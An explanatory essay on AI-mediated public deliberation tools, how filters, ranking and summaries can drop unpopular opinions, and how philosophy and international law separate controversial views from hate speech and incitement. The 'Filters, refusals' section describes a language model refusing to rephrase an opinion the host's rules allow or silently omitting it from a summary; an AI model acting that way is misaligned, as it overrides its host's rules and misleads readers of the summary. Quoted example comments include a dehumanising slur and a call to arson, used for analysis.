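# Separating controversial viewpoints from harmful content in AI-mediated deliberation tools

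## What are AI-mediated deliberation tools, and where can they remove or lose an opinion?

Public deliberation is the exchange of opinions and reasons among members of the public to inform or make a decision on a shared question. It requires more of people than a vote or a poll does. *Supporting Online Discussions* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2024) lists rationality (people give arguments), civility (they stay polite) and reciprocity (they listen and answer each other). *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) summarises the position of deliberative democracy theorists, who hold that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, and that adding up preferences is not enough.

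Deliberation tools are software through which a group exchanges opinions and reasons on a public question. They are an attempt to expand public deliberation, which has been small for most of its history. Citizens' assemblies usually seat 50 to 200 people, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), while open consultations draw so many comments that agencies struggle to process them. The host, the body that runs a deliberation and sets its rules, may be a city, a ministry, a charity or a company. Hosts now use AI to screen comments, prompt speakers, suggest wording, choose who sees what and write up the result. At any of these steps, a safeguard against abuse may remove an opinion, or a sorting rule unrelated to abuse may leave it out.

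### The main kinds of tool

Polis is open-source software, dating from 2012, in which participants vote on short statements. They see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone. Polis then sorts people into groups that voted alike, using ordinary statistics, not a language model. Taiwan used Polis when working out how to regulate Uber, Austria ran it alongside its 2022 climate assembly, and the German left-wing movement Aufstehen used it to ask more than 33,000 people what the movement should stand for. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, which had a median of 332 participants.

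The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform replaces the human chair in video discussions where 8 to 15 people work through a prepared agenda. The software manages a speaking queue, limits the length of each turn, privately encourages quiet participants to speak and flags toxic speech. Human supervisors are available if problems arise. *Better than Human* (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 2025) gives the turn limit as 45 seconds. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025.

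Behrendt and colleagues added two AI modules to adhocracy+, an open-source forum for written debate. One labels each comment as for or against the proposal and shows participants a comment from the other side. The other scores comments for quality and moves the three highest-scoring to the top. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to draft statements of common ground from what participants have written.

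Engaged California is a government programme run by the state's Office of Data and Innovation. Its first round, in 2025, was about recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires, and its second asked state employees how to make government more efficient. The third, on AI and work, opened to every resident in May 2026. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), anyone could submit ideas, and a smaller group would then discuss them in live forums. Engaged California's *What we heard* page reports over 2,700 participants.

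### One comment, step by step

Suppose a city asks residents about a popular plan to close its main street to cars, and a shopkeeper writes, "Close Main Street to cars and half the shops will be dead in a year. The council doesn't give a damn about people who work for a living." The opinion is unpopular and the tone is rude, but the comment threatens nobody. Few tools would put a comment through all of the following steps, and the order varies.

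**The entry filter.** A filter is a program that labels a text as acceptable or not. A crude filter matches words, so "damn" may be enough for a text to be labelled unacceptable. A trained one estimates how likely readers are to find the text abusive. What happens next depends on the host. The KOSMO project built a dashboard for adhocracy+ on which a model flags uncivil comments and human moderators decide whether to block them. Under the *Digital Moderation Policy* (2026) of the Nevada Forum, a civic forum in that state, a comment is flagged automatically, its author gets a message about the flag, and staff then make a decision. The policy bans "inflammatory language that undermines respectful engagement", which could cover the shopkeeper's second sentence, although it also states that moderation does not serve to suppress viewpoints. Staff log the reason for each removal, but the Forum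 does not publish the log, so outsiders cannot check whether removals affect one side more than another. The consultation platform EngagementHQ also informs authors, by email, under Granicus' *EngagementHQ Moderation Rules* (2022).

Removal at this step may be rare. Engaged California's director and Weinberg wrote in a May 2026 Miami Herald opinion piece that fewer than 5 percent of posts in the wildfire round needed moderation, and that most of those were spam. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, credits the civil tone to moderation norms, structured prompts and a facilitative manner. The figure comes from people close to the programme. It also describes about 900 people affected by the fires, who had to follow a pledge of civility under the rules on Engaged California's *What we heard* page for that round. The share could be quite different in a consultation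 on immigration.

**The moderator's prompt.** An automated moderator steers a live discussion mainly by what it brings up. On the Stanford platform, organisers vet arguments on each proposal beforehand. The screen displays only those arguments, and the nudges suggest whichever of them the group has discussed least. This helps unpopular arguments that are on the list. An argument that no organiser thought of is neither displayed nor suggested, so its speaker has to keep it in the discussion using their own speaking turns. Because the software deletes nothing and the group does hear the argument, the speaker has little way of knowing that the prompts moved the discussion to other arguments.

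Some evidence suggests that automated moderation does not skew discussions overall. Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned Finnish participants to a physical room with a human moderator, a video call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report similar shifts of opinion in all three. But an average shift does not show whether participants considered a rare argument. Yen-Ting Hsu, a Taiwanese practitioner whose criticism the Friedrich Naumann Foundation recorded, argued that equal speaking turns still favor people with more cultural capital, because they find persuasive words faster.

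Some tools ask for a politer version of a comment. Konveio's *Commenting and Moderation* says the consultation tool's profanity filter asks authors to rephrase their comments themselves. A language model can also write the new version. A rewording such as "I am worried about the effect on local shops" keeps the shopkeeper's subject but loses the forecast (half of them, within a year) and the accusation against the council. If the tool asks for consent, the author can see and refuse the change, so this loss is easier to notice than most, but a person in a hurry may well accept it. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which suggested rephrasings improved conversations between political opponents without shifting anyone's views on policy. That result is reassuring about manipulation, but it leaves open whether the reworded messages still expressed everything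 their authors meant.

**Ranking and routing.** A comment that stays up can still go unread. The quality score in adhocracy+ is a weighted sum of twenty predicted features of a comment, including whether it gives a justification, proposes a solution, refers to other users or uses sarcasm. The developers estimated the weights from ratings by non-experts. A blunt prediction without reasons will probably not rank in the top three. The module that pairs opponents allows only two stances, "in favor" and "against", and neither fits a resident who wants the street closed only on Sundays.

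Polis draws the next statement for each voter at random, but with unequal weights. From the source code, Gelauff gives the weight as

priority = [(1 − p) · (E + 1) · a · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of responses so far. The share of agreement is a = (agreements + 1)/(S + 2), the share of passes is p = (passes + 1)/(S + 2), and E is larger for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last factor gives new statements a boost that fades as responses come in. Agreement raises the weight directly, while disagreement can raise it only through E. For example, if two statements have the same E and ten responses each, all agreeing with the first and all disagreeing with the second, then a is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. The ratio is 11, and squaring it makes the first statement 121 times as likely to come up next.

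Passes lower a statement's weight more than disagreements do. If the first three voters pass on the shopkeeper's statement, perhaps because it is rude or they are unsure, its weight falls to 1/256 of what three agreements would have given it, again with E equal. Few people may see it after that, and Polis does not tell the author why the votes stopped. But a statement that sharply splits the groups regains some weight through E. Polis also did not always use this formula. It drew all statements with equal weight before 2018 and, because of a bug, again from March 2025 to July 2026.

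At the end, somebody has to summarize the comments in a document that officials will read. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes doing this with 2,477 comments from 1,469 people. The team first wanted to count the most popular solutions, but found the comments too layered to count and settled on 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Researchers built the first list of categories by sorting a random sample by hand. A language model then applied the categories to the rest, and engineers compared its labels with the researchers'.

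A rare opinion can be lost in that first, human stage. If the sample were 200 of the 2,477 comments, chosen at random, it would miss an opinion found in only five of them about two times in three, and that opinion would then start without its own category. In a hypothetical case from Weinberg's 2026 article, 200 out of 10,000 people raise a transit plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary lists their comments under "community impact". Similarly, the shopkeeper would presumably find a line about economic concerns. Commenters can hardly detect this loss without the underlying comments, because a vague summary of their opinion is not false. In California, the Office published its labelled dataset, and Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* reports that the raw data from the AI round is open to independent analysis.

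### Moderation in Polis

On Polis, many statements can disappear through decisions that have little to do with harm. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, explains the rules in *Moderation*. Under strict moderation, the default, participants see a statement only after the host accepts it, while under permissive moderation they see it immediately and the host can remove it later. The difference matters most when a host is slow or absent, because new statements then stay hidden under the strict setting and visible under the permissive one. In Gelauff's main set, 59 of the 115 conversations with a known setting used strict moderation.

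The Project recommends rejecting spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea. Spam is easy to spot, but duplicates take judgement. In the Project's own example, if "We need better traffic management" is already in, the host should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". Yet a person could agree that traffic is badly managed and still oppose any new scheme to manage it. (The Project does advise keeping statements that differ subtly in meaning.) The rule against several ideas makes sense because nobody can tell which half of a double statement a voter agreed with. The shopkeeper's comment would break this rule. A careful host would split it into two new statements, losing the link between them, while a busy host might just reject it.

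Polis doesn't tell participants whether their statements were accepted or rejected, so the author of a rejected statement may conclude that nobody was interested. However, the full data export contains every statement and marks the rejected ones, and the Project encourages hosts to publish it. Polis is therefore less open than the Nevada Forum towards authors but far more open towards anyone who wants to audit the host.

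Gelauff's audit found that hosts had rejected 45 to 48 percent of statements across all conversations combined, though the share in the median conversation was much lower. Participants had cast 180,944 votes on statements that hosts later rejected, about a tenth of them automatic votes from the people who wrote the statements. Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it groups people. The rejected statements had drawn more passes than the others but not significantly more disagreement, which is more consistent with hosts removing clutter than removing dissent. However, this comparison covers only statements that received votes, so it leaves out any that a strict host rejected before anyone else saw them.

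Researchers who reuse the data tend to exclude rejected opinions again. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses Polis conversations from Taiwan and Austria but keeps only the statements that the platform marks as included, which drops roughly half of each export.

### Filters, refusals and written policies

A guardrail is any automatic safeguard that blocks, holds or alters content. Guardrails take several forms, and hosts can inspect and correct some far more easily than others.

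A filter is a separate part of the tool that takes in a text and returns a label or a score. Google's Perspective API, for example, scores comments for toxicity. The host can choose the score at which the tool holds back a comment, record every decision and run old comments through the filter again after a change.

A refusal occurs when a language model declines all or part of a request because its developers trained it to. The city council hosting a deliberation didn't choose this behaviour and may have no setting to change it. If a participant asks the model to rephrase a harsh opinion about immigration that the host's rules allow, the model may openly decline. It may also leave that opinion out when summarising five hundred comments, and readers are unlikely to notice because the summary still reads well.

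A written moderation policy consists of rules in ordinary language that the host sends to a general-purpose model along with each comment. The host can publish the policy and rewrite it in an afternoon, but the model's training determines how it interprets a word like "respectful". The California Office of Data and Innovation had a similar problem when it used a model to label comments. The model sometimes attached all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not classify, and the team never learned exactly why. The team added detail to the instructions, labelled the last difficult cases by hand, and now records which instructions and model version it used.

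A tool built on a language model inherits that model's biases and weaknesses, whatever rules the host writes. Enríquez and colleagues review evidence that language models have a political slant, reflect values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and perform worse in languages other than English. Most of this evidence comes from tests of general models, so it shows a risk for deliberation tools but doesn't measure the damage in any of them. A host who switches to a new model may therefore change the moderation without changing any rules.

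### Minority opinion and minority group

A minority opinion is one that few participants hold, while a minority group is a social group that is small or disadvantaged. The shopkeeper holds a minority opinion but may not belong to a minority group, and many people from minority groups will share the majority's view of the street.

Writers on deliberation often conflate views that few people hold with the views of minority demographic groups. Weinberg's 200 comments are few and also concern an immigrant neighbourhood, so if a summary lost them, we couldn't tell which of the two was the reason. Enríquez and colleagues write that "minority viewpoints" are often underrepresented in training data and in AI summaries. Their sources include Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who compared models' answers with those of American demographic groups, and Zhu and colleagues (2025), who examined how summaries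 treat perspectives that few people hold. A model can misrepresent a demographic group's opinions without dropping rare perspectives from its summaries, and vice versa.

Unfairness to a group and unfairness to an opinion also require different tests. A researcher can test whether a filter is unfair to a group by comparing how it treats the same message in that group's dialect and in standard English. The test for unfairness to an opinion keeps the language fixed and reverses the opinion. A tool could pass one test and fail the other. California's staff have a dashboard that shows where feedback is missing, so that they can seek out people from every region and industry. It could show that no farm workers had written in, but not that an objection had been lost from the comments staff already had.

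## What separates an unpopular opinion from harmful speech?

A removal is wrongful only if the host's own rules allow the comment, so a host has to know which features of a comment its rules cover. "Harmful" is too loose a word to identify them, because people apply it to comments that have little in common. A rule can cover four features. The position is what the author believes or wants done. The manner is how the author puts it, including swearing, insults and shouting in capitals. The target is the person or group the comment is about, including the standing it gives them. The act is what the author does by posting. Most comments only express a view, but some threaten a person, publish somebody's private address or urge others to commit a crime.

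Suppose a city asks residents how it should house newly arrived migrants, and four participants want immigration to stop. The first writes, "Immigration should stop." The second writes, "Stop the fucking immigration, this policy is bullshit." The third writes, "Immigration should stop, because these people are subhuman." The fourth writes, "Immigration should stop. Let's burn down the Harbour Street hostel tonight."

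| Rule | Plain claim | Profane claim | "Subhuman" claim | Call to burn the hostel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position: no calls to end immigration | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Manner: no profanity or insults | Kept | Removed | Depends on the list of insults | Kept |
| Target: no denial of a group's equal worth | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept, unless the rule also covers violence against a group |
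| Act: no threats, incitement or private data | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |

Only the rule about positions removes the plain claim, so a host that wants to hear every opinion on migration can't have such a rule, even an unwritten one. An unwritten rule can be hard to notice because three of the four comments it removes are rude, degrading or dangerous, and anyone who reads through them will find good reasons for most of the removals. A reviewer can detect the rule by checking whether the plain claim was removed too.

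The rule about manner removes the profane claim but keeps the call to arson, which contains no rude words. It is also easy to evade, since someone could reword the "subhuman" claim to say that migrants are, regrettably, a lower form of life, and no list of insults would catch it. The rule about acts is narrow, but it also covers a comment unlike any of the four, such as "The hostel's manager lives at 14 Elm Row." That sentence is polite and takes no position, but posting it during an angry debate could put the manager in danger.

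The same words can be an unpopular opinion in one setting and harmful speech in another. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that someone who delivers it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, whether in a speech or on a placard, may deserve punishment. Likewise, "The Harbour Street hostel is ruining this town" is an ordinary contribution to a consultation that closes in three months, but could be incitement in a live chat among people already standing outside the hostel. A filter that checks one comment at a time, without information about its audience or timing, cannot distinguish the two. Legal tests for incitement depend heavily on such circumstances.

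### Incivility and intolerance

In *Beyond Incivility* (2022), the communication researcher Patrícia Rossini treats incivility as a matter of tone and intolerance as a matter of substance. A comment is uncivil if deleting a swear word or an insult would make it civil without changing its substance. An intolerant comment derogates or silences people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or sexuality, attacks their rights, or threatens them. Deleting two words from the profane claim about immigration leaves something close to the plain one, whereas deleting "subhuman" removes the author's whole reason.

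Rossini measured how often incivility and intolerance occur together in comments on 157 political stories that the Brazilian news portal UOL shared on Facebook in 2015. Two coders labelled 12,330 comments, some from Facebook and some from the sites that had published the stories. They classed 37.8 percent as uncivil and 7.8 percent as intolerant. Only 10.8 percent of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48 percent of the intolerant comments were civil in tone.

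These figures show how a rule about tone would perform as a rule against intolerance. A filter that found every uncivil comment in the sample without error would remove about 4,660 comments. Roughly 500 of these would be intolerant, so about nine in ten removed comments would be merely rude. The filter would also leave up some 460 intolerant comments because they were polite. Better software would not fix this, since the hypothetical filter already makes no mistakes about tone.

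Hosts also want comments that give reasons for their opinions, and the odds that a Brazilian comment did so were about 61 percent higher if it was uncivil and about 21 percent lower if it was intolerant. Rossini also concludes that intolerance thrives in like-minded discussions, where nobody contests it, but the evidence for that is weaker because the statistical model showed no significant link between intolerance and disagreement in the thread. The news sites moderated their comments, so some of the worst had probably been removed before Rossini collected the sample. Comment sections also have no agenda, facilitator or decision to inform, so deliberation tools presumably attract less of both kinds of speech, in proportions that could be quite different.

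Rossini's category of intolerance includes violent threats, so it covers both the "subhuman" claim and the call to burn the hostel. A host should treat the two separately. A threat against a councillor is dangerous even if it has nothing to do with the councillor's religion or origins, and a host may need to report a threat to the police but not a slur.

Who or what a comment attacks also matters. *Toxic for Whom* (Rossini, 2019) argues for distinguishing between offending a person, expressing an opinion and attacking democratic values. *More Than Just Shouting* (Rossini, 2021), which analysed comments on Facebook and news sites, found that much of the vitriol was aimed at politicians and came with justified opinions. The shopkeeper's comment that the council "doesn't give a damn" about working people is of this kind. A rule against insulting other participants would allow it, but extending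 the rule to insults against anyone would protect the council from its critics in a consultation it is running.

A toxicity score combines most of these features in one number. In Perspective, Google's filter, a toxic comment is defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Swearing, insults, slurs and threats can each raise the score, so a host who sees 0.8 doesn't know whether the author swore at a policy or degraded a group. A courteous proposal to take away people's votes may well score low. Changing the threshold won't help much, because a stricter one removes more swearing but may still leave the courteous proposal up, while a looser one lets through more rude opinions and more rude intolerance.

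Perspective also offers separate scores for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, so a host can at least set a different rule for each. But substance is harder to label than tone. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*, from 2024, used crowdworkers to label 13,000 American political tweets for impolite style and intolerant substance, then tested the leading classifiers of the time. The classifiers had difficulty because the labels often depend on social knowledge that isn't in the tweet. Newer language models may do better.

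Ordinary readers seem to make much the same distinction as Rossini. In *Differential Perceptions of and Reactions to Incivil and Intolerant User Comments*, Kümpel and Unkel (2023) ran a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 964 German internet users. Some of the comments they wrote for it contained incivility, meaning profanity or attacks on an argument, and others contained intolerance, meaning offensive stereotypes or violent threats. Intolerant statements consistently made readers rate a comment as more offensive and more harmful to society, and made them more inclined to delete it. Uncivil statements had none of these effects. The result held across many reasonable ways of analyzing the data.

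That is fairly good evidence against treating swearing as a mild form of hate speech, although it concerns what people say they would do with invented comments. Stereotypes and threats are also the easier cases of intolerance, and the experiment did not include a calmly worded proposal to reduce a group's rights. Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, designed a study that comes closer, with 2,000 people in each of Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mock posts about women or LGBT people are discriminatory, hateful or threatening, and each type has a civil and an uncivil version. They predicted that readers would mind discrimination least and would judge the same intolerance more harshly when it was rude. If they are right, polite discrimination is the intolerance readers are least likely to report,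 and the researchers note that platforms' rules often don't cover it either.

Some political scientists doubt that rules about manner can target anything fixed. In *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026), Vargiu, Nai and Garzia argue that incivility is only ever a perception, which depends on context. Their experiment with 1,884 Americans varied who made an uncivil attack, how and when. The claim matters more for a host that bans "disrespect" than for one that bans a list of words, because a moderator who has to judge respect may end up judging authors by which side they are on.

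### What theories of public debate allow

Mill's defence of unpopular opinions is mostly about what listeners lose. A silenced opinion may be true, or may contain part of a truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely right, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. The number of dissenters makes no difference. Mill wrote that if all of humanity except one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them.

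Mill argues that we are entitled to act on a belief because others have been free to refute it and have failed. This is his reply to the objection that governments, which already act on fallible judgement when they set taxes or go to war, should also be able to suppress opinions they honestly think dangerous. A city can build the hostel on the assumption that it is a good idea, but if it also deletes the objections, it removes its grounds for that assumption.

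Many hosts would accept all of this but also require people to be polite, a condition Mill anticipated. He argued that people take offence whenever an attack on their opinion is hard to answer, so a test of offence penalises strong arguments. He also thought that society condemns sarcasm and invective only when people use them against the prevailing opinion. Those who hold unpopular views must speak with careful moderation to get a hearing, while their opponents can call them wicked and be praised for it. Mill opposed legal restrictions on either side's language and left it to public opinion to censure unfairness on both sides. His claim about one-sided enforcement rests on observation of Victorian society rather than measurement, but a host can test it by comparing removal rates for equally rude comments on each side of a question.

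The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Under the rules he set out in earlier work on discourse ethics, anyone able to speak may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express any need, and nobody may use force to stop them. These rules barely address politeness, although people sometimes cite Habermas in support of polite debate. They allow the plain claim about immigration, and the profane one if its author will give reasons when asked. The "subhuman" claim is different because it denies that some of the people affected are partners whose agreement counts, and the call to burn the hostel replaces argument with force.

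Other theorists object that requiring reasoned argument favours some speakers over others. In "Against Deliberation", Sanders (1997) drew on studies of American juries, in which men, white people and people of higher status tended to speak more and have more influence. Sanders proposed making room for testimony, in which people describe their own situation without having to frame it as an argument for the common good. Iris Marion Young made a related criticism, summarised in Evergreen State College's *Norms of Deliberation as Culturally Specific*, that the norms of deliberation favour formal, tightly reasoned speech and that a person's style of speaking can keep them from being heard as an equal. Young wanted to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to argument, partly because a story can show others what a policy is like for the people who live under it. Scudder (2015) restates the claim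 the two writers share, that rules admitting only rational argument favour those in power, including white men, and exclude groups that rely on emotional speech or rhetoric.

This criticism applies directly to the comment-ranking module in adhocracy+, which rewards comments that give a justification. A resident's comment describing a night in the hostel without drawing a conclusion may rank below a neighbour's comment that justifies a weaker case. Equal speaking time won't remove the problem either. Lupia and Norton (2017) argue in *Inequality Is Always in the Room* that procedures that appear equal are not enough to make a decision legitimate, because language and power still shape who can say what.

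The evidence from juries is about face-to-face talk in which everybody can see who is speaking, so it may not apply to anonymous text. The argument also isn't tied to one political side. Young and Sanders had women, ethnic minorities and poorer people in mind, but a man who left school at fifteen and swears about immigration can make the same complaint about a filter trained to prefer educated prose. The complaint is about manner, so it gives no reason to leave a threat posted. It would also be a stretch to read it as a defence of the "subhuman" claim, which makes equal participation harder for the people Young and Sanders wanted to include.

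In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that hoping for agreement is a mistake, because political conflict is permanent and every consensus leaves somebody out. She thinks democracy should instead turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. If institutions push passionate disagreement out of politics, she argues, it returns as a clash of identities that nobody can negotiate. On this view, an angry demand to stop immigration is normal politics, and a tool that rewrites it as a "concern about capacity" hides the conflict from the people who have to settle it.

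Mouffe does set a limit, which is that adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality for all, even though they will disagree about what these require. *On the Political* (2005) adds that drawing this line is itself a political decision, which people should always be able to contest. A host who took that seriously would publish the rule, admit to having chosen it and let participants argue against it. Calling a comment "toxic" because a filter gave it a high score makes the host's choice of rule look like an objective measurement.

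Leaving an opinion up also doesn't guarantee that anyone considers it. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues that free speech and a diverse group are not enough to make people confront opposing arguments, so organisers should have people present the contrary case. Manin thinks this improves decisions and treats the minority with respect. Mill had a similar idea, pointing out that even the Catholic Church hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares someone a saint. In the hostel example, a host can commission the best case against the hostel, which would help its opponents more than a lenient filter would.

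### A polite proposal to take away rights

None of these theories gives a host grounds to remove the plain claim, and none protects the call to arson. They help much less with a comment such as "I respectfully propose that residents born abroad, including those who are now citizens, should no longer vote in city elections." The comment is polite and contains no threat, but its proposal would give some participants a lower standing than their neighbours because of where they were born. Here the position is itself the attack on those participants, so a host can't remove one and keep the other.

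The case is hard under Habermas's principle. The foreign-born could hardly be expected to agree to the proposal, so it would fail as a valid norm. But people establish that by discussing it, and the rules of discussion allow anyone to introduce any claim.

Jeremy Waldron makes the best-known philosophical case for restricting hate speech in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He wants the law to protect people's dignity, not to shield them from offence. By dignity he means a person's basic standing as an accepted member of society. People who have that standing can go to work, shop and take their children to school without wondering whether others accept their right to be there. Waldron calls this confidence "assurance" and treats it as a public good that everyone helps to supply. Posters and websites that describe a group as vermin or as unfit for citizenship undermine that assurance. People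 who hate the group also learn from them that others share their hatred.

On this argument, the proposal about foreign-born voters is harmful however respectfully it is worded, because a naturalised citizen who reads it still learns that some neighbours want her to be a citizen in name only. But Waldron also defends hate-speech laws by arguing that they usually leave people a lawful way to express much the same opinion in more moderate words. That defence supports removing the "subhuman" claim, since its author can still call for an end to immigration, but it doesn't support removing the polite proposal. The proposal is already the moderate version, so a host who removes it is banning the opinion itself rather than regulating how people express it.

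A broad rule against proposals to take away rights would also remove much ordinary political debate. Britain bars most convicted prisoners from voting, and most countries reserve national elections for citizens, so the rule would forbid people from defending existing laws. One of Rossini's examples of intolerance is the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. Few would defend that now, but nineteenth-century legislatures debated such restrictions at length. A host could narrow the rule to rights that people would lose because of who they are. That would permit arguments for denying prisoners the vote, since they lose it because of what they did. But opponents and defenders of immigration will disagree about whether being a non-citizen is part of who someone is.

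Ronald Dworkin argues against banning hate speech in the foreword to *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009). He says it is fair to enforce a law on people who voted against it only if every citizen had both a vote and a fair chance to express opinions, fears and even prejudices before the majority decided. Laws against discrimination in jobs and housing are "downstream" of that debate, while bans on hate speech act "upstream" by restricting the debate itself. If the state silences bigots upstream, Dworkin says, it spoils its justification for making them obey the downstream laws. The state can still punish threats and direct incitement to violence.

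People may be allowed to argue for a policy without being allowed to carry it out. Dworkin held that democracy means self-government by people of equal status, so a majority that takes away a minority's right to vote has not acted democratically. He could therefore let a participant propose ending the vote for foreign-born citizens while denying that any amount of support would make the policy legitimate.

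Waldron replies to the argument from legitimacy that, if legitimacy were all or nothing, any restriction on racist abuse would leave a country unable to enforce its discrimination laws fairly against racists. He finds that hard to believe of the many democracies that have both kinds of law. He argues that legitimacy must therefore be a matter of degree, and that a narrow ban on vilification reduces it only slightly when the speaker can make the same case in other words. This seems right about the "subhuman" claim, but it is less convincing about the polite proposal because, as noted above, the speaker has no other words in which to make it.

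A second difficulty for Dworkin comes from his own premise. If foreign-born residents leave a discussion because it keeps returning to whether they should count, the others decide without hearing from them. Dworkin could answer that nobody has forbidden them to speak, and that being discouraged from speaking is different from being silenced by the state. Sanders and Young would find that answer too formal. How often people leave is an empirical question, and Rossini and colleagues planned to measure, among other reactions, whether people who see intolerant posts withdraw from political discussion.

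Both philosophers were writing about criminal law. Dworkin's objection is somewhat weaker when a host deletes a comment, because the author isn't fined and can post it elsewhere. How much weaker depends on the deliberation's influence. Exclusion from a citizens' panel that will effectively decide the matter is close to losing a voice, while exclusion from one of a dozen open consultations is a much smaller loss. Waldron's argument also changes, because a single comment in a long thread is less visible than a poster at a bus stop, but readers may take its presence on the city's own website as a sign of official tolerance.

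We therefore have to infer part of what Waldron and Dworkin would each advise a host. If somebody raised the proposal in the housing consultation, a host who followed Waldron would have reason to remove it, since the consultation can achieve its purpose without it. A host who followed Dworkin could move it elsewhere as off-topic, but only under a rule that applied equally to off-topic comments from the other side.

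Suppose the debate is about whether foreign-born citizens should keep the vote. On Waldron's argument, a city that asks its residents this question damages assurance more than any commenter could, so it should refuse to ask. If it has no choice, perhaps because campaigners have forced a referendum, it has to let supporters state their proposal. It could still remove claims that the foreign-born are inferior or disloyal by nature, and say publicly that they take part as equals. A host following Dworkin would leave even those claims up, short of threats and incitement, because they are some supporters' actual reasons. It would make sure that opponents could answer, and would tell participants at the start that a majority in the deliberation cannot take away anyone's vote.

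Both hosts keep the polite proposal once the question is on the agenda, but they disagree about whether the question belongs there and which reasons people may give for the proposal. Polis has no replies, so a foreign-born participant could answer the proposal only by submitting a separate statement, which the people who had voted on the proposal might never see. A host who keeps the proposal up because others can answer it therefore needs software that lets participants reply to it directly.

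## What do free-expression laws and standards ask of the host?

A host needs a rule for handling the proposal to take the vote from foreign-born citizens by the day its consultation opens, even if philosophers still disagree about the proposal. The law limits which rules the host may choose, and those limits depend on the country and on whether the host is part of government. A city in Georgia, a charity in Georgia and a city in Germany could each face different legal limits on how they handle the same comment.

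### International law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, binds more than 170 states. Article 19 forbids any interference with a person's opinions. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information and ideas of all kinds, but a state may restrict this freedom if the restriction passes three tests. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained these tests in its General Comment No. 34 (2011).

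The test of legality requires a rule that people can find, that is precise enough for them to know what it forbids, and that doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. The test of legitimate aim allows restrictions only for reasons on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. Politeness is not on the list, so a public host that bans insults has to argue that they affect somebody's rights, for instance by driving people out of the discussion. The test of necessity and proportionality requires that the restriction works, that no milder one is available, and that the loss to the speaker doesn't outweigh the gain. The state must also show a direct and immediate connection between the words and the harm.

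A filter that deletes every comment with a toxicity score above 0.8 would have trouble meeting these tests. Residents cannot tell from a published rule which comments will score above 0.8, and holding a comment until a person has read it would be less restrictive than deleting it.

Article 20 requires states to ban any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, although the bans must still pass the tests in Article 19. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech its own constitution protects.

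The Rabat Plan of Action lists six factors for deciding when incitement is serious enough to be a crime. Experts convened by the UN human rights office agreed on it in Morocco in 2012. The table applies the factors to a comment that a resident with no public role posted in the city's three-month housing consultation: "Immigration should stop, because these people are subhuman."

| Factor | What a court considers | The "subhuman" comment |
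|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | A local argument about a hostel, with no recent violence |
| Speaker | Position and influence over the audience | An ordinary resident |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | Unclear, since the comment asks for a change of policy |
| Content and form | How provocative and direct the words are, and what kind of argument they make | Degrading, but doesn't urge anyone to act against migrants |
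| Extent | Audience size, reach and repetition | One comment that a few hundred people may read |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether the words would probably lead to harmful action | Low |

Only the content counts clearly against the author, so a prosecution on these terms would probably fail. If a deputy mayor posted the same sentence in a live chat the night after someone threw a bottle through the hostel's window, the speaker, the context and the likelihood of harm would also count against the author. A filter that receives only the text can assess just the content, which is one of the six factors.

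The Rabat threshold applies to criminal punishment, though. The Plan also recognises speech that is not criminal but may justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty, and speech that justifies no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Deleting a comment is much milder than prosecuting its author, so a public host could probably remove the "subhuman" claim without proving that violence was likely. It would still need a published rule, an aim from the list (such as protecting the rights of migrants taking part), and a reason why asking the author to rephrase wouldn't be enough.

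Removing the polite proposal about foreign-born voters is harder to justify. Article 20 covers incitement to discrimination, but only where somebody advocates hatred, which the Rabat Plan defines as intense and irrational enmity towards a group. A calm argument about who should vote doesn't obviously qualify, and the Committee gives political debate especially strong protection.

### What the UN asks of companies

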